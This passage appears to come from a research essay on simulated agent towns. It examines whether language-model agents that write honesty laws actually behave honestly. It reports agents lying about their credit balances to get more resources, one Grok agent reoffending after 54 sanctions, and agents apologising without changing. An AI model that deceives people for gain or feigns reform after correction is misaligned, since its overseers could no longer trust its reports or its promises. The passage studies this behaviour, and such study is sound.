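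The pattern of the breaches matters more than their number. A driver who supports a speed limit slows down near a school, speeds less than people who oppose the limit, and doesn't complain about the fine. Agents that favour honesty should likewise lie less than agents that never endorse it, and require a bigger reward to lie. If they lie for one credit as readily as for twenty, or tell the truth only when a lie would gain them nothing, their honesty law doesn't affect their decisions. A double standard would be equally strong evidence against their favouring honesty. An agent that reports every liar in town but lies freely itself probably favours having honest neighbours rather than honesty in general.

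How agents respond to being caught is also useful evidence, but only if researchers look at actions. Anagnou and Salge point out that agents may apologise after a sanction and promise to change, then carry on as before. Returning stolen credits would be better evidence of change than an apology. In the rebuilt Grok town, one of the studies in *Guardrails Between Agents*, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, which seem to have made no difference to its behaviour. Agents that offended again after being punished typically did so within about an hour of game time.

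Anchor's breaches are still poor evidence against Grok having any particular disposition, because Anchor's role requires it to manufacture conflict. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's stingy host believes there is beer in his fridge but doesn't mention it because he doesn't want to share. Breaches count most when the brief doesn't call for them, they happen across many roles and settings, and the agent gains little from them.

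The false pleas in the Claude town come closer to that description. No published role tells an agent to lie about its credits, and the agents that begged still had some. But energy runs down constantly in that world, so an agent that wants a reserve has an obvious reason to ask for more. To judge how much the lies count against honesty, researchers need to know how often Claude's agents told the truth when a lie would have helped them. Anyone can check this by comparing the ledger with every message in which an agent states its balance. If the agents told the truth in several hundred such messages and lied in six episodes, they are about as honest as most people who write honesty laws. If most of their pleas were false, a law they wrote against lying would deserve very little weight.
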